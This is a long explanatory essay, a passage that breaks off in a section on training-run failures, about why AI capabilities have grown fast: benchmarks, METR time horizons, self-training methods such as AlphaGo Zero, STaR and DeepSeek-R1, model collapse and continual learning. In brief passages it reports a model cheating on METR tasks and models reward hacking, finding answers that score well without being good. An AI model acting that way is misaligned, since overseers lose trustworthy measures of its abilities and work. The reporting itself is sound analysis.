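# Why AI progress has been fast: self-training, computing power, algorithms and the record of other technologies

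## How fast AI has improved and how a model is built

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with language and computer code have improved quickly since about 2019. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about two seconds, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* in the newsletter Second Thoughts. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

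A common explanation for this pace is that AI trains itself continuously, without human help. Other people point to better algorithms and data, the use of AI in AI research, or more computing power. The computing power used to train the largest language models, measured by the amount of arithmetic, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. Several of these explanations can be right at once, so the useful question is how much each cause contributes. Answering it requires knowing how a model is built and how researchers measure what it can do.

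### How developers build a model

A present-day AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers and outputs numbers that are converted back into text. Its behavior depends on its weights, usually many billions of numbers that start out random. Developers adjust the weights in training runs, each of which is a period of computation with a beginning and an end.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and other data and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that token more likely. It repeats this in batches over trillions of tokens. No one has to label the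 data, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages because they all help it predict text. After pretraining, it can continue a document well but is still rather bad at carrying out tasks.

Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a short program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or a set of tests for code. For ordinary conversation, it is often a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The model finds the right steps by trial and error, so no one has to show them to it.

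Models trained this way to work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering are called reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that about a year later, all major general-purpose models had been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the same ingredients: pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend.

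Developers test a model during training and again before release. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Outsiders sometimes test models too. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, were among those who tested Claude Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

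A model's weights are normally fixed at release, and conversations with it don't change them. The model can still seem to learn within a conversation, because the whole exchange so far is part of its input. A new conversation starts without that exchange, unless the product has stored some notes and adds them to the input as text. To change the weights, the developer has to train the model further and release the result.

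### Three meanings of "AI trains itself"

The most literal meaning is that a model changes its own weights slightly with every exchange it has with a user. Researchers call this continual learning.

Someone who says that AI trains itself may instead mean self-training, in which a model learns from outputs that it or an earlier version of it produced. This happens within a training run. Reinforcement learning is one form, since the scorer grades the model's own attempts. Self-play is another, in which a system learns by playing games against itself or working on tasks it sets for itself. A self-training run can go on for a long time without human examples, but people still decide to start it, and it still ends.

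The phrase can also refer to research, where AI systems now do part of the work that leads to the next model, such as writing code or monitoring training runs. If each better AI helps more with building the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. This can happen without any change to the helping model's weights. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. It adds that humans remain central to the work.

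Claims about continual learning, self-training and AI-assisted research need to be tested separately, because they are easy to confuse and evidence for one is often used to argue for another. For example, the fact that AI agents write most of a laboratory's code doesn't show whether its released models alter their own weights. Similarly, if a model got better at mathematics by learning from its own attempts, that doesn't show who designed the training run.

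### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The pace of AI progress is hard to measure because benchmarks become saturated. Models score near zero on a new benchmark, but within months or a few years the best ones get nearly everything right, and their scores no longer show which model is better. A harder benchmark then replaces it, but scores on the two can't be compared.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to stitch the benchmarks together. They give every model *m* one number for its capability, C, and every benchmark *b* two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is then

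score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units above it should score 98%. A third unit would add less than two percentage points, which is how the formula represents saturation.

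A computer estimates the difficulties by searching for the values of C, D and α that together best fit the real results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because different benchmarks share some of the same models. If an old model and a middling one took the same easy test, and the middling one and a new one took the same hard test, the old and new models can be compared even without a benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues put neither release dates nor computing power into the fit, so the steady rise they found was not built into the method.

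The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version of this. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and past scores can shift a little when new results come in.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. That is a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in about thirteen months. It fits the trend Epoch AI reported in its update of 5 November 2026, in which the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

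### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and sets out the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first times paid professionals as they do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, but for some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates instead. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve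 crosses 50%.

People often take a two-hour horizon to mean that the model works alone for two hours. It doesn't: the two hours are the human's, and the agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Nor does the model manage any given two-hour task on every other try. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success rate one demands also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, had a horizon of about 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%, by the figures that Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

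GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes in early 2025. METR's paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new measurement in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to The Information, as relayed by Faisal, the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper's figure was seven months, but some coverage, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, which would make the pace look almost unchanged.

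Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth factors. Something that doubles every *d* months doubles 12/d times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). A doubling time of 3.6 months gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, and a doubling time of seven months gives about 3.3. The two trends therefore differ by a factor of about three after one year and about nine after two.

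The increase from two seconds in 2019 to a 40-hour week in late 2026 is a factor of 72,000, or about sixteen doublings in seven and a half years. That is one doubling about every five and a half months, consistent with a slower trend followed by a faster one. This is only a rough check, because it mixes different sets of tasks.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Arguments about the speed of AI often mix up three quantities. The level is how capable the best model is now, such as 166 on the index. The rate is how quickly the level changes, such as 14 points a year. Acceleration is an increase in the rate. Rapid progress at a steady rate is not acceleration, even if each new model looks impressive.

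There is a complication, which is that the same models trace a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on METR's measure. Ho and colleagues compared the two and found that equal steps in capability go with equal multiplications of the time horizon. Their fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the index's original scale, which gives a horizon of just under four minutes. GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives about three hours. Another step of the same size would again multiply the horizon by 48, bringing it to about 145 hours. The two steps are equal on the index, but the first adds about three hours to the horizon and the second would add nearly six days. The fit is decent but not perfect, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

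According to Epoch AI, 5 points on the published index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is somewhat faster, but the two measures broadly agree.

Acceleration therefore has to be defined on a particular scale. On the ECI it means a steeper line, and on METR's measure it means a shorter doubling time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, and that both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

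It is less clear whether a further acceleration has begun. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's own version of the index seemed to show six months of progress in two months. Todd was wary of reading much into this, because one model barely moves a trend line. Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have made an unusually large jump in training compute that it could not repeat. He thought these explanations more plausible than a feedback loop in research, though he ruled nothing out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks has nearly doubled in speed. Epoch's index for the whole field, however, still shows a straight line since September 2024.

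### Where the measurements run out

For most of 2026, METR's test suite had too few long tasks. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR itself called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated, shortly after METR enlarged it.

At that end of the scale, small scoring decisions change the result greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not endorse any of these figures. The November update helps by adding much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates, and any errors in them carry over into the horizon. The working-week figure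 for GPT-6 Astra is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The ECI has a milder form of the same problem. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the fit has little data there, and Ho and colleagues think it probably overstates how hard those benchmarks are. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which inflates its score. A single number also hides how a model's ability varies between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

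A more serious problem for measuring AI progress in general is that both instruments rely heavily on tasks a computer can grade, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

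METR's original tasks were tidy too. Its researchers rated them for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16, and the longer ones averaged 3.2, with none above 8; writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15, as Second Thoughts points out. For the November update METR included work that calls for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard that it sets for employees, including the two at the top of the ECI, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

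Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models are far less capable on real work than METR's chart implies. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict.

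He seems to be right about how capable agents are. OpenAI's agents completed a little under half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, while METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, more than ten times as long. His case is weaker on how fast agents are improving. OpenAI also estimates that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, better than they did in March on tasks half as long. At that modest success rate, the length of the real tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months. These are the company's own estimates, and the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time may well be growing more slowly, but agents seem to be improving fast even on messy work.

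## The view that AI improves by training itself

The best argument that self-training caused this improvement is that it can supply more training material than people can. Human text is finite, and worked solutions to hard problems are scarce because experts have to write them. A machine can produce its own practice, score it and learn from the scores on thousands of chips at once, and the practice gets better as the machine does. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, demonstrated this most clearly in 2017 with a program that plays the board game Go.

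### AlphaGo Zero

Earlier versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo started by learning from thousands of human games, and one of them beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program started with random weights and random play. Its only input was the position of the black and white stones, though DeepMind also supplied the rules of Go and a search algorithm, which looks ahead by trying out moves.

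The program improved by playing itself in a loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the details for AlphaZero, a successor that works in almost the same way:

1. The network takes in a board position. It outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win.
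2. The search algorithm plays out many continuations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has seldom tried. The number of times it chose each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because they reflect what happens several moves later.
3. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z.
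4. The training program adjusts the weights so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.

The quantity that the last step reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, the search picks it 60% of the time, and the player who makes it goes on to win from a position that the network valued at 0.2. The update raises the 10% towards 60%. It also raises the 0.2 towards 1, which shrinks the first term from its current value of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves for the network to learn from.

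After each round of training, AlphaGo Zero also tested the new player against the best one so far, and used the new player to generate further training games only if it won more than 55% of their matches. AlphaZero dropped this step.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in its first three days of training, or about 19 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. After those three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had defeated the world number one. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a version on human games, which learned faster at first but ended up weaker.

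AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training and lost none of their 100 games. AlphaZero could train this quickly because it used 5,000 chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games from those four hours.

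However, Silver and colleagues had to train a separate copy for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Board games are also unusually convenient for self-play because a computer can simulate them perfectly and the rules determine who won. In Go one side always wins, so even two random players produce something to learn from in their first game, whereas random strings of words almost never solve an algebra problem.

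### Learning from answers that turn out right

Language models get around this because pretraining enables them to solve at least some problems. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early self-training loop on that basis. They started with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and a set of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. They showed the model about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question. They then trained the model on the solutions that reached the right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model until its score stopped rising.

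In the basic loop, a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to its training, so Zelikman and colleagues added a second step for these failures. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. If it succeeded, they removed the hint and added the solution to the training set as though the model had found it unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model's score rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training it on the answers alone gave only 60%, while GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73% after training on the answers. On grade-school mathematics, the model's score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%, so it still got most problems wrong.

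The addition experiments show how such a loop can reach harder problems. At first, GPT-J was right less than 1% of the time on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without hints, it learned in stages, and generally did badly on sums of a given length until it could do the shorter ones. With hints, it could learn several lengths at once. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums of up to five digits.

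### A problem solved one time in twenty

A little arithmetic shows why sampling many answers is so useful. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 64 of 64 attempts fail is 0.95^64, or about 3.8%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96.2%,

and the average number of successes is 64 × 0.05 = 3.2. A model that looks hopeless on this problem if it gets only one attempt will nearly always produce a correct solution to learn from. The chance falls quickly for harder problems:

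| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If training keeps only correct solutions and all 64 attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. The developer can run more attempts, offer a hint, or set the problem aside until practice on easier ones has raised the success rate. If that practice raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of the 64 attempts succeeds rises from 6% to 47%.

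*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, describes V-STaR, which uses the wrong answers that STaR discards. V-STaR trains a verifier, a second model that learns from these errors to judge solutions, and improves it together with the main model. The survey reports gains of 4% to 17% in test accuracy on common code and mathematics benchmarks.

### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable rewards

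DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this kind of practice at scale on a strong model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained but not trained further. They applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model any worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program gave one reward for a correct final result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The rewards did not depend on how the model reasoned.

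The training program then compared each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it, is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the reward for that answer. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, 4 are correct with a reward of 1, and 12 are wrong with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success gets a strong push. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the group has nothing to teach about correctness. Practice is therefore most useful on problems of middling difficulty.

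Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. That is roughly the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted, accuracy was 86.7%. Both scores after training were well above the average human competitor's.

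The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often. The word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. Guo and colleagues had not taught it to do any of this. This is the best evidence for the view that AI trains itself, because reinforcement learning took the model from mediocre to very good at competition mathematics without any human solutions to imitate in that stage.

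But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To make DeepSeek-R1, the version for general use, the researchers added thousands of conversational examples and further rounds of training. R1 did only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to another model's, R1 scored 87.6%, against 24.7% for R1-Zero. The additional data and preference training helped far more with ordinary use than with mathematics.

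Part of that data came from the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since added R1, reports that an intermediate version of the model generated candidate answers. DeepSeek selected the best and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. Data that a model generates for training is called synthetic data, and developers can also use it to train other models. DeepSeek used it to teach several smaller models to reason, and they did better than their ordinary versions. Good reasoning that one model finds through trial and error, which takes a lot of computation, can then be passed on to other models with little computation.

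### Models that set their own problems

DeepSeek still had to supply the questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a language model write its own. The tasks are small computer programs with inputs and outputs. In one kind of task, the model proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The computer also checks that the program has valid syntax, is safe, and gives the same result every time.

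A program, an input and an output can be used to make three kinds of exercise. In the first, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In the second, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. For the third, the proposer takes an existing program and writes several new inputs and a description, and the solver has to reconstruct the program from examples. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so no one has to write an answer key.

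*Absolute Zero* is the closest equivalent in language models to AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, because the supply of problems no longer depends on people. The problems do have to be the right difficulty. If every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, comparing the attempts gives no training signal. Self-play in Go sets the right level automatically, since the opponent is always about as good as the player. The tasks in *Absolute Zero* must also be ones a computer can run, so it is far from clear that the same method would produce a good lawyer.

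### The loop needs a good model to start from

Critics of the self-training view can point out that these language models start from an enormous amount of human work. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. This data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues think this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Even *Absolute Zero* lists a pretrained model as its algorithm's first requirement, so the "zero" in its name refers only to the later training.

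The self-training loop doesn't start if the initial model is too weak, because a model has to do better than chance before its successes are worth learning from. Zelikman and colleagues tried their method with GPT-2, and it failed even on arithmetic.

A defender can reply that needing human text at the start doesn't limit how far self-training can take a model, and this seems right. A student may need a textbook and still go on to prove something that isn't in it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player with no human games, and R1-Zero surpassed the average human competitor with no human solutions in its reinforcement learning. But a better starting model makes the later training more productive, and that model comes from pretraining. Self-training therefore doesn't account for R1-Zero's whole score, because pretraining on trillions of tokens made its first correct answers possible.

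### The loop needs something to check the answers

The need for a reliable verifier is a more serious limit. Guo and colleagues say their approach requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. They avoided using a neural network to score reasoning problems because in large-scale reinforcement learning the model tends to find answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. For general conversation they had to use a learned scorer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because training with it for longer risked reward hacking.

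Checking also has to be fast. R1 improved little on its predecessor in software engineering, which Guo and colleagues attribute to slow evaluations that kept them from applying much reinforcement learning there. Developers have since made much more progress on software, but slow checking remains a problem for work whose results take months to appear, such as a business plan or a medical treatment.

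Checking only a model's final answers, even against a correct answer key, can reward bad reasoning, because the model is sometimes right by luck. CommonsenseQA has five choices per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found solutions that gave the right answer but merely asserted that it fitted the question. Sampling more varied answers made this problem worse because it produced more lucky successes. In arithmetic, the model's written working eventually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

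Models can partly avoid the need for an answer key. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), an early survey, describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which a model improved its reasoning without labelled answers. The method samples several solutions to a question and treats the most common answer as correct. R1-Zero's AIME results suggest why this can work, since its most common answer was right more often (86.7%) than a single answer (77.9%).

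But agreement can't always replace a checker. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, training on the most frequent answer would make the mistake more common. The method helps on the limited set of problems where the model already gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Developers can also use a stronger model as the scorer, or write detailed marking criteria for the scorer to apply. Both approaches probably extend self-training to some writing and research tasks, but the model being trained can learn to fool the scorer.

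If checkers matter this much, self-training should help most where answers are easy to check, and the measurements roughly show this. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was in programming and mathematics, and models have done much worse on office work and on designing new AI evaluations. This pattern is good evidence that self-training has contributed a lot, but also that it does not explain progress in every area.

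### Model collapse

According to a well-known argument, self-training should make models worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. In a process the paper calls model collapse, the models first lost rare features of the original data, and later their output became badly distorted.

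Suppose a fact appears in 1% of the original sentences, and the first model reproduces it at that rate. If the next model learns from 100 of the first model's sentences, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Once the fact has disappeared, no later model in the chain can learn it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts, and errors build up as well as omissions.

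This is a strong argument against training each new model only on unselected output from the last one, but developers don't have to do that. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided collapse if synthetic data was added to the original data instead of replacing it. The original data then keeps supplying the rare facts in every round.

Selection also matters, and STaR and R1-Zero use an answer key or a set of tests to sort the model's good attempts from the bad before training on them. This adds information from outside the model, which an unfiltered chain lacks. Both methods have other safeguards. Zelikman and colleagues returned to the original pretrained model at every round and trained it on the latest solutions, instead of continuing to train the same model. DeepSeek limited how far any one update could move the model and penalized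 it for drifting from a reference copy, which the company replaced every 400 steps.

Self-training can still have unwanted side effects when it works. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR's focus on accuracy often makes calibration much worse, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to how often it is right. R1-Zero also mixed languages, and when DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one, the model's performance fell slightly. These problems are real but much less severe than model collapse. Model collapse is a reason to be careful with synthetic data, but it is weak evidence that self-training cannot drive progress.

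### New abilities or more reliable ones

A harder dispute is over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. It can only reward solutions that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it may only make them more frequent. To test this, Yue and colleagues gave models trained with reinforcement learning, and the base models they came from, many attempts at each problem (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, 2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given a large number of attempts.

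This can happen even when training has clearly been useful. Suppose training raises the success rate from 5% to 80% on one problem but lowers it from 2% to zero on another that needs an unusual approach. On a single attempt, the trained model is far better. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 96% chance of solving the first and a 73% chance of solving the second, so it solves about 1.7 of the two on average, while the trained model solves only the first. Reinforcement learning has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of things it tries.

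DeepSeek's own account of R1 partly supports this reading. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks. Other evidence points against it. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. In a later experiment on addition, Zelikman and colleagues' model solved many sums with nine or ten digits, although it had trained on none that long.

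AlphaGo Zero showed that reinforcement learning can create new abilities when the signal is good and training goes on long enough. It started with random weights, so its skill had to come from playing itself. It's less clear how much of this has happened in language models, because training starts from a capable model and developers don't publish the details of their largest runs. Short runs seem mostly to sharpen abilities the model already has, while longer runs on varied tasks seem to add some new ones.

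The distinction between sharpening existing abilities and teaching new ones also matters less for the pace of progress than it first appears. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and an error at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time (0.8^20 is 0.012). At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. Sharpening could therefore lengthen time horizons a great deal without teaching a model any step it couldn't already do.

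### How much of the record self-training explains

The timing of the recent speed-up is consistent with self-training being one cause. Since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. Self-training probably explains only part of that 8-point difference, which is a little over half of the yearly gain. Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer, and over the same period developers improved their data and spent more on training, including on reinforcement learning itself.

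Self-training of this kind explains much less of the earlier progress. The time horizon grew about 150-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, which accounts for about seven of the roughly sixteen doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra. All seven came before the first reasoning model. Developers already used reinforcement learning by then, but mainly to make models follow instructions and give answers that people preferred. STaR also existed, as a research method that had raised a small model's score on grade-school mathematics to 10.7%.

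AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 how powerful self-play can be in a game with exact rules and a clear result. But its weights were of no use for language, and the language models of the next several years learned mainly by predicting human text. Self-training has been important since late 2024, chiefly in mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check, so it does not explain most of the progress of the preceding decade.

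## How often training stops, and whether it matters

Training inside AI companies does sometimes stop, though it is close enough to continuous that the interruptions are worth measuring. A model also does not keep learning while people use it. People who say that AI trains itself often add that it does so continuously and without disruption, which is untrue whichever kind of training they mean.

### Released models do not learn from use

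A released model's weights are normally fixed, so everyone who uses the same version gets the same weights. A developer may collect conversations and train on them later, but the results reach users only in a new version. Meta added recent web pages late in Llama 3's pretraining to extend the model's knowledge to a later date, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but the model has no information about events after that date unless someone includes it in the input.

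Continual learning would remove this wait. The main obstacle is that new training overwrites old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in their 1989 paper, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They trained a small network on sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then trained it on sums involving two. After a single round of the new training, it could no longer answer the earlier sums properly.

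A model with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

both weights are 1, and it has correctly learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1. A new lesson requires (1, 1) to give 4. The model gives 2, so training raises both weights equally until each is 2. The new answer is now right, but the old input gives 2 instead of 1. Weights of 1 and 3 would have satisfied both lessons, but nothing in the new example favoured them. If training alternates between the old example and the new one, it does find them.

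Mixing old material into the new training is therefore a dependable remedy, but it's expensive when the old material runs to trillions of tokens. Another remedy is to protect the weights that earlier tasks depend on. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss,

Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old tasks. In the two-weight example, the old lesson depends only on the first weight, so the penalty holds that one near 1 and leaves the second free to rise to 3. With this method, one network learned ten Atari games in turn, though it played them less well than ten separate networks would have.

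Even if forgetting weren't a problem, developers would have reasons to keep weights fixed. They test a particular version before release, and the results would become less relevant to a model that changed every day. Users can also teach a system things its developer doesn't want. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, within a day of its launch in 2016 because users had got it to post racist messages. Also, most conversations don't end with a reliable sign of whether the answer was good.

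Narrow products have come closer to continual learning. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes one, a model in Cursor's code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, which gives it an immediate score. Cursor needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. Even at that speed, each update replaced one fixed version with another. The largest developers were still planning separate training runs at the end of 2026, and general assistants remembered their users mainly by storing notes.

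### Failures during a training run

Training runs stop often. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives the most detailed public account, although the run is now old. In 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or for changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

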